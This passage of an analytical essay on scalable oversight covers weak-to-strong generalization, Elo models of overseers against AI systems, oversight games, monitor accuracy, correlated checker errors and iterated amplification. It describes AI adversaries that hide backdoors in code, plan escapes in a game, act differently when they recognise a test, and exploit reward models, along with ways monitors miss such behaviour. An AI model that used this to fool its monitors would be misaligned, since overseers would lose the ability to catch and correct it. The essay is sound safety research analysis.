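|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The last column is the PGR calculated from errors, with zero error as the ceiling. The student is already infinitely wide, so widening it can't change these numbers. Reducing the teacher's error by a factor of 10 reduces the student's error by a factor of 100.

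In this model, the order of limits does not matter. Even if an infinitely wide student trains for too long, its error only rises back to the teacher's. As the teacher's error goes to zero, so does the student's, no matter how fast the student's width grows. The toy function lacks this kind of uniform guarantee, which holds here because the student only fits the teacher's labels and never searches for the ones that are wrong.

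### When a student reaches the floor

Oliveira and Paquette show that the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's when all parts of the target are equally complex, the teacher is wide enough to learn them, and training stops in the right window. A student that stops too early has not learned the target, and one that trains for too long also copies the teacher's random errors. The result rests on an approximation that they have not proved for these networks, but their simulations match it closely.

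Targets that mix simple and complex parts can prevent the full improvement. In one of their examples, the teacher can learn both parts, but by the time the student has learned the small complex part, it has started to copy the teacher's errors in the large simple part. The student's lowest error is then proportional to the teacher's error to the power 5/3. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of about 0.02 instead of 0.01.

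In another example, the teacher cannot capture the complex part at all. Its error still goes to zero as the problem grows, because the complex part makes up a shrinking share of the target. But even the best student improves on the teacher by no more than a constant factor, because the labels contain almost no information about that part. An overseer with no concept of some kind of harm would be in the same position, and a low average error would not reveal the problem if the harm were rare.

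Medvedev and colleagues prove that the first teacher's error still limits a chain of these students. A student that sees only labels cannot restore information missing from the first set of labels.

However, their bound does not apply to students that start from a pretrained model, such as those of Burns and colleagues. A pretrained model may have learned from its text what the teacher leaves out. The theory does not settle whether pretraining also teaches it the aspects of a task that people cannot judge.

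Theoretical results on classification, where the answer is a category instead of a number, are more varied. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also advises against training for too long on weak labels. But *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* describes a model in which the student can succeed even when the teacher's labels are close to random guesses. This is compatible with a floor on squared error because a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary. If the teacher's predictions point in the right direction but are far too small, a student that copies them has a large squared error but may still classify nearly everything correctly.

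### Improving the teacher and the student together

The floor describes one teacher at a time. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead study whether the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's as the teacher's training set grows. The teacher learns from n correct but noisy labels. The widths of both networks, the amount of data the teacher labels and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights that keeps a network from fitting noise) all change as powers of n.

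The answer depends on what is wrong with the teacher:

- If the teacher's width and regularization are already the best possible, no student has a faster rate.
- If the teacher's error comes mostly from fitting noise, a student with suitable settings always has a faster rate.
- If the teacher's error comes mostly from being too simple, a student can have a faster rate only under narrower conditions, one of which is that it is wider than the teacher.

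The improvement can be large. In one case the formulas cover, the lowest achievable error is proportional to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of correct labels, so a thousand times as many labels cut the error to a hundredth. A teacher with too little regularization may gain nothing from the extra labels because it keeps fitting their noise. A well-tuned student trained only on this teacher's predictions can still achieve the n^(−2/3) rate, provided that the amount of data the teacher labels grows at least as fast as n.

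The student outperforms a teacher that fits noise by being more restrained, not by being more capable in the ordinary sense. With unlimited data from the teacher, it must even be narrower than the teacher to do so. The information was already in the correct labels, and a better-tuned teacher would have extracted it. For human oversight, this suggests that a student can compensate for inconsistent raters, but the best possible rate still depends on how much correct information reaches the teacher.

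### How many labels the student should see

The amount of data the teacher labels has its own effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) isolate this effect by using the same kind of linear model for teacher and student and training both in the same way until each fits its data exactly. Inputs have p dimensions, and the student trains on m examples labeled by the teacher.

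If m is at least p, the labels determine the teacher completely and the student is an exact copy. If m is smaller, the student keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and it tends to keep more in directions where the inputs vary a lot. It loses some of the teacher's errors and some of its knowledge, and it outperforms the teacher only if the lost errors outweigh the lost knowledge.

Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction is i to the power −a, so it falls off faster when a is larger. They then let m, p and the number of correct labels the teacher saw grow in proportion. For a between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher at every ratio of m to p below 1. For a between 2 and about 2.4, the student beats the teacher above a critical ratio and does worse below it. The critical ratio depends on a, the noise in the correct labels and how many of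 them the teacher saw.

If the critical ratio is 1/4 and the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, a student that sees 2,000 of the teacher's labels does worse than the teacher, and one that sees 5,000 does better. A student that sees 10,000 or more does exactly as well as the teacher.

The result can be different if m stays fixed while p grows. For the same range of a, and with little noise, no fixed number of labels produces an improvement. As in logistic regression, an analysis that holds one quantity fixed misses an effect that appears when the two grow together.

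They also study students wider than their teachers. If the student's width and the number of labels both exceed p, the student again copies the teacher exactly. They connect this to 2025 experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more data labelled by the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

C therefore has several parts, and the limit depends on which of them grows. A wider student that stops training early can have an error close to the square of the teacher's, but a student with unlimited width, data and training time has the same error as the teacher. In these models, keeping the overseer fixed produces a system that judges as the overseer does, including its mistakes. That is disappointing, but less severe than the total failure the toy function predicts.

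### Students that look for the supervisor's mistakes

The students in these experiments and theories are trained only to match labels, so they gain nothing from finding examples that the supervisor will mislabel. The evidence therefore bears on Yudkowsky's claim that a system which learns to predict human ratings also learns the raters' errors, and it shows that students learn only some of those errors. It has little bearing on the claim that a capable system may choose outputs to mislead its overseers.

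A reward model trained on weak labels will face this kind of pressure from any policy optimized against it, even if no system intends to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, and they list training a policy against them as a test for future work. The experiments on overoptimization give a reason for caution, because training against a more accurate judge sometimes produced a worse policy.

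Weak models may also make different mistakes from people. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from human text. Such systems could copy a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. In their experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, possibly because pretraining had not taught them to imitate small models. If so, the PGR with human supervisors could be lower.

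They began testing this objection by giving students different kinds of artificial errors. Students generalized better when the errors were hard to imitate, and the confidence term could still help when they were easy to imitate. These results support the worry about human mistakes but also suggest that developers could address it.

Pretraining may have made the experiments too easy in another way. The pretraining data probably included discussions of many of the test questions, written by people who knew the answers. No such text will exist for knowledge that nobody has. To check whether weak labels can bring out abilities that people had not demonstrated in a model's training data, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The students were much more accurate than AlexNet. This answers the objection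 for recognising objects in images, though people are very good at that task and the researchers could easily check the results.

More recent theory explains why the kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students that learn from several supervisors. A student inherits the errors that it can represent and filters out the others. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in the direction of their largest errors, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A small model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human rater in an experiment, even if it is equally accurate.

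Li and Cai also prove that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data which situation they are in. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisor predictions and resulting students, but different correct answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. The developer cannot tell the cases apart by training further or comparing the supervisors, but can do so with a limited number of correct labels. The number of labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students are still unresolved, not on the size of the student.

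Overseers may therefore not need correct answers to every hard question, only to enough of them to find out which of their own mistakes the student has inherited. They could get these answers from questions that a formal checker can settle or from forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Nobody can ever check some judgments, such as whether a plan has a harmful side effect that people have no concept of. For these, overseers would have to assume that the student inherits the same kinds of mistakes as it did on checkable questions. That assumption would fail if the student recognised checkable questions and behaved differently on them.

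Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Such a study would use real human mistakes on tasks where adults know the answers. To address the remaining objection, it would also have to reward the student when the children accept its wrong answers.

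## Whether the gap between overseer and overseen predicts success

The toy function, O/(O + C), depends only on the ratio of C to O. If real oversight works this way, the ratio alone is enough to predict the result, regardless of the task or the overseer's method.

So far O has included everything that helps an overseer reach a correct verdict, so the ratio predicts success almost by definition. To test the claim, O and C must stand for things that people can measure separately and before the contest, such as the general ability of two AI models.

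### The toy function as a chess rating

The Elo formula gives an overseer with rating E_O this chance of beating a system with rating E_C:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_C − E_O)/400))

Let O = 10^(E_O/400) and C = 10^(E_C/400). The power of ten in the formula is then C/O, so P = 1/(1 + C/O) = O/(O + C), which is the toy function. A gap of 400 points is a tenfold ratio between O and C. An overseer 400 points behind the system wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

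The numbers 10 and 400 are chess conventions. Elo ratings also have no natural zero, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so researchers must choose one, such as the rating of a player that moves at random. Adding 100 points to every rating multiplies O and C by the same factor, so it doesn't change any prediction.

Strength has natural units in one kind of contest. Suppose two programs attempt the same task by drawing random solutions from the same source, and each submits its best. If one draws n solutions and the other draws m, each of the n + m solutions is equally likely to be the best, so the first program wins with probability n/(n + m). Drawing ten times as many solutions therefore adds exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a reference line for judging how efficiently AI agents turn extra computing power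 into better results.

Only the ratio matters in this contest, because both sides gain strength from attempts in the same way. But an overseer and the system it checks do different jobs, so extra ability may help one more than the other.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues measured how much general ability helps each side in games between an overseer (the "Guard") and an adversary trying to defeat oversight ("Houdini"). They had 15 language models play four such games. With few exceptions, every model played both roles against every other model. They used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

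The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They then plotted the ratings within each game against these general ratings.

They expected a model's task rating to depend on its general ability in three stages. A model with too little general ability cannot play the game at all, so its rating stays at a low plateau. Above some threshold, the rating rises linearly with general ability. Once a model plays as well as the game allows, its rating stays at a high plateau.

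All three parts appeared in a simple counting game. Players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The language models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle, and levelled off among models whose programs had found the winning strategy. The player who starts can always win, so no amount of ability helps the other player against a perfect opponent.

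If the adversary's task rating reaches a plateau, a fixed overseer keeps the same chance of success however much further C rises. The sumcheck protocol is an extreme case, since its guarantee in the earlier example with 20 variables is equivalent to a lead of about 6,600 Elo points for the verifier, however capable the prover is.

The four oversight games gave different results:

| Game | Overseer | Adversary | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises |
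|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden Mafia member | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | A judge | The debaters | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A programmer who hides a fault | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor | An AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat |

In three of the games, general ability helped the overseer more than the adversary. The debate results in the table come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Two other question sets gave a similar pattern, but on a fourth, BoolQ, more capable judges did hardly any better. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' line to be flat because debaters work against each other. Debate also has a floor that the other games lack, because a judge who ignores the arguments and guesses between two answers is right half the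 time.

Backdoor Code is the exception, though its overseers started with a large advantage. Even the strongest adversaries won little more than half their games against the weakest reviewers. Engels and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because the working ones were more likely to get past the reviewer. The steep line therefore reflects programming skill more than deception. If that is the whole explanation, the line should level off once nearly all the altered programs work.

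In Wargames, a third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided who won. This may partly explain the adversaries' flat line, since a fixed narrator may not recognise a better plan. Another reason, Engels and colleagues suggest, is that weak and strong models all tried much the same strategies. The flat line is uncertain, because in their online summary they describe the adversary's rating as rising slowly and the fit as less clean than the overseer's.

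### Why the same gap can give different results

Let m_G be the slope of the overseer's line, meaning the number of task points it gains per point of general ability, and m_H the slope of the adversary's. Suppose the overseer has general rating g and the system it checks has general rating g + D, where the gap D never changes. On the straight parts of the lines, their task ratings are

overseer: a_G + m_G × g

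system: a_H + m_H × (g + D)

where a_G and a_H are the heights at which the lines start. Subtracting gives the system's lead in the task:

lead = (a_H − a_G) + m_H × D + (m_H − m_G) × g

As both sides improve, only the last term changes. If m_G is larger than m_H, the lead falls without limit and the overseer's chance of success tends to 1. If m_G is smaller, the lead grows without limit and the chance tends to 0. If the slopes are equal, the chance stays constant.

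The table shows this for a fixed general gap of 200 points, with both lines starting at the same height:

| General progress by both sides | m_G = 1, m_H = 0.5 | m_G = 1, m_H = 1 | m_G = 0.5, m_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| 1,000 points | 91% | 24% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 points | 99.4% | 24% | 0.1% |

A head start for the overseer delays failure in the last column but does not prevent it. With a head start of 1,000 task points, the overseer would be ahead at first, but the adversary would catch up after 1,600 points of general progress. Backdoor Code could be such a case, because overseers start well ahead there and adversaries gain faster.

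In terms of general strength, the success function becomes

P = O^(m_G) / (O^(m_G) + k × C^(m_H))

where the constant k depends on the starting heights. The ratio of C to O determines P only when the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, keeping P constant requires O to grow in proportion to C raised to the power m_H/m_G. If the overseer's slope is twice the adversary's, O only has to grow as the square root of C. In the original toy function, that path led to certain failure. If the adversary's slope is twice the overseer's, an overseer that merely keeps pace will eventually fail, and O has to grow as the square of C.

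A fixed overseer still eventually fails whenever m_H is above zero and the adversary never reaches a plateau. If m_H is zero, as the lines for Debate and Wargames suggest, the overseer's chance of success does not change as C grows, and the fixed-overseer argument would fail in those two of the four games. But Engels and colleagues list general ratings only from 1,103 to 1,377. People would prefer the best of these models to the worst about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a ratio of C to O of less than 5. A flat line over so short a range is little evidence about what happens when C grows without limit.

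A capable system might also choose which game to play. If it could cause a disaster either by hiding a fault in code or by persuading a judge, overseers are no more likely to stop both attempts than to stop the one they handle worse. Steep overseer slopes in most games therefore do not make up for a shallow slope in one.

Canale proves a similar result for developers controlling several risks at once. In the long run, the risk with the largest exponent determines whether the total effort outgrows the budget. Canale also proves that measurements on small models underestimate the exponent that applies to large ones. For example, suppose one risk requires effort of 100 × N^0.5 and another requires N^1.2, where N is the model's capability. At N = 1 the total grows roughly as N^0.51, so a budget proportional to N looks safe. At N = 10,000 the total grows roughly as N^1.10, faster than the budget.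 Early oversight games could mislead in the same way if weak models still rarely use the method of attack that improves most with ability.

### How far to trust the measured slopes

Engels and colleagues prompted the adversaries in these games to deceive rather than training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and could not be fine-tuned. They say that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial system could do. If training improves deception more in capable models than in weak ones, the adversary slopes are also too low.

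Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because people also vote for answers whose style they like. Engels and colleagues think this may explain why some weaker models did not fit the expected pattern in the counting game. This problem affects the comparison between the two slopes less than it affects each slope. Doubling every general rating, for example, would halve both slopes, but the same line would still be steeper. A scale could distort the comparison more if it put the models in the wrong order, or if 100 points meant a large improvement among weak models and a small one among strong models. In the second case, the same rating gap would represent different gaps in ability at different levels.

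The models are also old, and the highest-rated, a version of GPT-4o, is far behind the systems developers now have to oversee. The tasks were simplified too. Each altered program was a single file, and a person could often see the fault. In Wargames, a model had to describe an escape but not carry it out.

Even where the slopes favour the overseer, the results provide little evidence about whether oversight in any of these games could meet a strict safety standard. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American standard for nuclear reactors, which limits core damage to less than once in 10,000 years. To lose no more than one contest in 10,000, an overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 task points, which is almost six times the whole range of general ratings in the experiment.

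### What the overseer can see

Some oversight fails for reasons unrelated to ability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested AI monitors on a privacy fault that can occur when one server handles several customers. A user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the detail belongs to the user or has leaked from another customer's record.

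If the assistant gives a plausible address, the transcript looks the same in both cases. No monitor can do better than chance, however intelligent it is. If the assistant says that the delivery address is "O+", a blood type, something has obviously gone wrong. Between these extremes, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + TV/2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different clean and leaking transcripts are. It is 0 when the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean exchanges that it approves, so a monitor that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

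At TV = 0, the toy function is wrong for any choice of slopes. It predicts that an overseer of unlimited strength will always succeed against a system of fixed capability, but the overseer's accuracy stays at 50%. Raising O helps only if O includes access to more evidence.

At TV = 1, a program of about 20 lines scored 100% by checking whether the value belonged to the right field. Nine language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%, or 39.1 points lower. The shortfall ranged from 30 to 49 points, and Xu found no sign that more capable models did better (the rank correlation between capability and shortfall was 0.15, p = 0.71). Several of the most advanced models were among the worst because they gave nearly every transcript the same verdict.

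Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models tested on both versions. The models could recognise a blood type, but most did not check for one unless prompted. At TV = 0 the added sentence made no difference, as the formula requires.

To catch leaks that look plausible, a monitor needs other evidence. It can repeat the request after changing the other customer's data, and if the answer changes, the data leaked. Xu tested this with and without a rule telling the monitor what to compare:

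| What the monitor has | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the correct stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the first row, the monitor's rule was to imagine a second run and compare the answers. The models usually repeated the value they had just read, so the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. More thinking did not make up for the missing evidence. Evidence without a rule was also of limited use, and one model scored 49% even when shown the correct value.

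Ability may still matter despite these results. The test covered only nine models, so it could detect only a strong relationship. After the models learned what to check for, 16.2 points of the shortfall remained, and Xu says ability may account for some of that. The faults were also accidental, so the experiment involved no attempt to deceive the monitor. Xu points out that if a system recognises a second run as a test, it could behave well during it, and C would then matter again.

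The best procedure also depended on the task. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where the second run reverses the user's stated opinion. With a second run and a rule, accuracy averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which scored in the high nineties on privacy leaks, scored at chance. GPT-4o did better without the rule (99%) than with it (89%). A single rating of each model's general oversight ability would have predicted these scores badly.

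Xu's benchmark is another example. Two advanced models checked an earlier version and approved all 40 of its categories. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so monitors could beat chance by looking at size alone. This flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings. The second model's approval added nothing because it missed the same flaw as the first.

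### Checkers that share the system's mistakes

A checker is useful only when it is right about something that the system got wrong. Two models may be equally accurate and make completely different mistakes, or the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a score that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

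The adjustment is necessary because accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. On questions with more than two options, Goel and colleagues count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they also account for each model's confidence.

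The effect on oversight is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions. If the system and its checker each have an error rate of e, the share of the system's errors that the checker misses is

e + κ(1 − e)

If the checker and the system each have an error rate of 10%, the checker misses 10% of the system's errors when their mistakes are unrelated and 55% when κ = 0.5. The two models are equally able in both cases, so the ratio of C to O is the same, but the checker misses more than five times as many errors in the second.

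Better models do not solve this. If both error rates fall to 1% while κ stays at 0.5, the checker still misses about half the remaining errors. As the error rates approach zero, the share it misses approaches κ. The total number of errors falls, but the checker adds less protection than its accuracy suggests.

Goel and colleagues found that κ tends to rise with ability. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the cause is still unclear. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

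If κ in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of errors the checker misses rises from 55% to about 80%. Undetected errors still fall from 5.5% of questions to 0.8%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each error can do, and more capable systems will probably make more important decisions.

Judges were also biased towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Even after adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves.

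Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, stronger students also gained less from weaker supervisors when their mistakes were similar. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35. Some of the gain came from the supervisor's having knowledge that the student lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the student got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student answered 42.2% of these correctly.

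Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational, because they did not make models more or less similar to see what changed. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how models fail in long tasks. None of their models was trying to exploit a checker's blind spots. A model that shares its checker's blind spots might find them harder to notice, but it could also learn to predict them by studying its own mistakes.

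### Overseers that have no single order

Overseers may not satisfy two assumptions behind Elo ratings. The first is that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The second is that odds multiply, so that if A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 10 to 1, A should beat C at odds of 100 to 1.

A strong overseer might see through almost every system but be fooled by one. A very crude overseer could compare each system's code with that one system's code, reject a match, and approve everything else. The crude overseer would rank near the bottom because almost any system can fool it, yet it would stop the one system that defeats the strong overseer.

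A single rating for each player cannot describe cases where the better overseer depends on the system. Suppose the strong overseer succeeds 90% of the time against system X and 10% against system Y, while the crude overseer succeeds 10% of the time against X and 90% against Y. The best Elo fit gives all four the same rating, so it predicts 50% for every contest and is wrong by 40 percentage points each time.

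The crude overseer is artificial, since someone would have to know the dangerous system's code in advance. But narrow checks are common. Xu's 20-line program, for example, can only spot a value of the wrong type, but it beat nine language models at that task. The weak supervisors that correctly answered questions their stronger students got wrong are another example, because a model that is weaker on average can still be better on some questions.

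Engels and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving each model a separate rating for each game and role. Within one game, ratings may still be a good summary if all the overseers use the same method and see the same evidence. Researchers can test this by fitting the ratings to some pairs of models and predicting the results of the remaining pairs. Large errors would mean that something other than a difference in strength was deciding the contests.

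When overseers cannot be ranked in a single order of ability, a weaker one can be a better addition than a stronger one. Suppose a developer already has a checker that catches 90% of faults. Adding a second that catches the same 90% still leaves 10% undetected, while adding one that catches only 30% leaves 7% if its misses are unrelated to the first checker's.

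## Amplification and chains of overseers

The most direct way to strengthen an overseer as AI improves is to have AI help it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method in which, in each round, copies of the latest model help a person train the next one.

### How iterated amplification works

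The method is for tasks that are too large for one person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person splits the question into parts and gives each part to a copy of the current model. One copy estimates the costs, another works out which neighbourhoods each design would serve badly, and another looks for risks. The person then decides how much weight each answer deserves. Together, the person and the copies form an overseer that is stronger than either alone (amplification), and a new model learns to give this overseer's answers directly (distillation). The rounds go like this:

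1. The person answers easy questions alone, and model 1 learns to give the same answers.
2. The person splits harder questions into easy ones, sends these to copies of model 1, and combines the replies. Model 2 learns to give the combined answer in one step.
3. The person splits still harder questions and sends the parts to copies of model 2. Model 3 learns from the result, and so on.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. In each round of training, M learns to imitate Amp(M). In the version the overview describes, Amp(M) also inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

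If the person asks three subquestions each time and every model imitates perfectly, model 1 does the work of one person. Model 2 does the work of four, because it imitates a person with three helpers. Model 3 does the work of 13, and model 10 the work of 29,524. No team of that size ever exists, because each round adds only one layer of helpers to what the last model has already learned.

A new model usually ends up slightly worse than the overseer it imitates. Suppose help from copies makes the overseer *a* times as strong as the current model, and the next model keeps a fraction *b* of that strength. Each new model is then *b* times as strong as the overseer that trained it, so the overseer stays ahead in every round, however capable both become.

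The model and its overseer both improve only if a × b is greater than 1, where a is the strength of a team of copies relative to one copy, and b is the share of the overseer's strength that the model keeps after training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the teamwork can be very inefficient, since a model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. But with a = 1.1, capability grows only if training loses less than about 9% of the overseer's strength. If it loses 5%, capability grows by 4.5% per round and takes about 52 rounds to increase tenfold. If it loses 10%, each model is weaker than the last.

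### Tests on toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a table links each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model has to find where a chain of up to 63 links leads. A short program took the person's place. To follow 40 links, it queried the model for the endpoint of the first 20, then for the endpoint of the next 20. The program could look up single links itself.

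The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required the program to split 6,000 to 24,000 questions. A second model learned to imitate the program and did most of the splitting. Amplification used about twice as much computing power per question as ordinary training.

These results show that training can remain stable when the model's teacher depends on the model. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that people can split up real problems, because the program already contained the right way to split each question.

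Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because the overseer needs several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how fast such losses can grow. If every question splits into three parts that must all be right, and the simplest answers are right 99% of the time, accuracy is 97% after one level, 91% after two, 76% after three and 44% after four.

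Checking can prevent this. The four-level tree contains 121 questions, including the original, so the final answer is right at least 99% of the time if each step goes wrong at most once in 12,100 attempts. *Odds Law* proves that splitting can stay reliable at any depth if and only if there is a checker whose verdicts give some information about which answers are right.

A weak checker can be enough if each step is checked several times. Suppose each step starts with a 1% error rate and each check catches 90% of the remaining errors. Three checks per step are enough for the tree of 121 questions, and six are enough for a tree of a million. But this only works if the checks miss different errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than people's, because AI systems share weights, data and training processes. Six checks by copies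 of one model may catch little more than one check.

### Helpers for judging instead of answering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to reward models. In recursive reward modeling, the method it proposes, each AI agent helps the user evaluate the next. A user training an agent to write fantasy novels, for instance, would otherwise have to read every draft. Simpler agents could summarise the plot, track character development and check the grammar, so the user could score a draft without reading all of it. The proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, as Christiano argued against Yudkowsky.

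The list of things to evaluate has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the novel copies another book, the next agent may copy freely. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and a second agent check it for omissions.

They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes by the next. If errors stay bounded, they say, one could argue by induction that every agent in the series is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. But this argument requires each agent to pass on alignment in full. If each agent keeps 99% of what the previous one got right, only about half is left after 70 steps.

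### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky criticised amplification at length in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. His main objection is that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out a plan that none of them understands. Christiano had described to him an organisation of people who each work for one day and pass on messages, without anyone seeing the whole task. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for arranging symbols so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. That person cannot use the room to order a favourite dish. Similarly, good people who each perform one step of a computation cannot steer it towards good ends if they don't know what it is doing.

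Some evidence already supports this concern. People have got harmful help from AI models by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than individual agents did, even when every agent in the team had been through safety training. But these teams were not trying to act as overseers, and no person was coordinating them as amplification requires.

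Christiano agrees that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He argues that systems become misaligned because something in them is searching hard for results that people do not want. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He accepts that the plan fails if the agents can become more capable only by running a powerful search that they do not understand.

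The question is whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts they still understand. Yudkowsky's test case is a team whose members know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. He doubts they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, except by operating a thinking machine they don't understand. Christiano suspects such teams could do things that look even harder, and proposes testing this by experiment.

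In the comments, Christiano asks whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. A commenter finds this plausible, because a newcomer could spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists had discovered and the rest of the week adding to it. With ten minutes each, nobody could learn enough to contribute, and the knowledge would exist only in the system as a whole. Christiano replies that a team might also divide the knowledge, with different people responsible for different parts of a theory. The length of each turn matters in practice because, according to Yudkowsky, training would need so many examples of human work that each could cover only about a day.

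Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the exchange, had a weak intuition that many important tasks cannot easily be split up, but he too was optimistic that experiments could resolve the question.

### The ceiling on an amplified person

Christiano also concedes that amplification can never do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He does not consider this a serious limit, because he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

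Yudkowsky is less sure that thinking for longer keeps producing better answers. He imagines a neural network that plays Go and whose moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to reach the first one's conclusions immediately, and then run the second one for longer still. If the original network's moves stop improving after a while, this accomplishes nothing, because the new network has no outside score to show which moves win. The Go program AlphaGo kept improving in a similar loop, but it had such a score, since the rules determine who won.

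In the growth rule, a falls towards 1 as the overseer approaches its ceiling. If amplification is the only source of capability, the models stop improving too, and the overseer keeps its lead. But developers can also train models on real-world results, such as whether a program runs or a drug works. C could then pass the ceiling while O stays near it, and the fixed-overseer problem would return, starting at a much higher level.

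### Overseers that know what the system knows

An overseer can be more capable than a system and still miss what the system has done. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube but much harder to show that it does nothing else.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general problem. A strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A for its outputs and wants A to do what B values. This works if B's estimate of an output's value reflects everything A knows about it, but B may lack that knowledge even though it is smarter. Suppose A multiplies two large primes and shows B only the product. B may be unable to find the factors, which A knows, even with a thousand times A's computing power. O must therefore include both access to what the system knows and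 the ability to reason about it.

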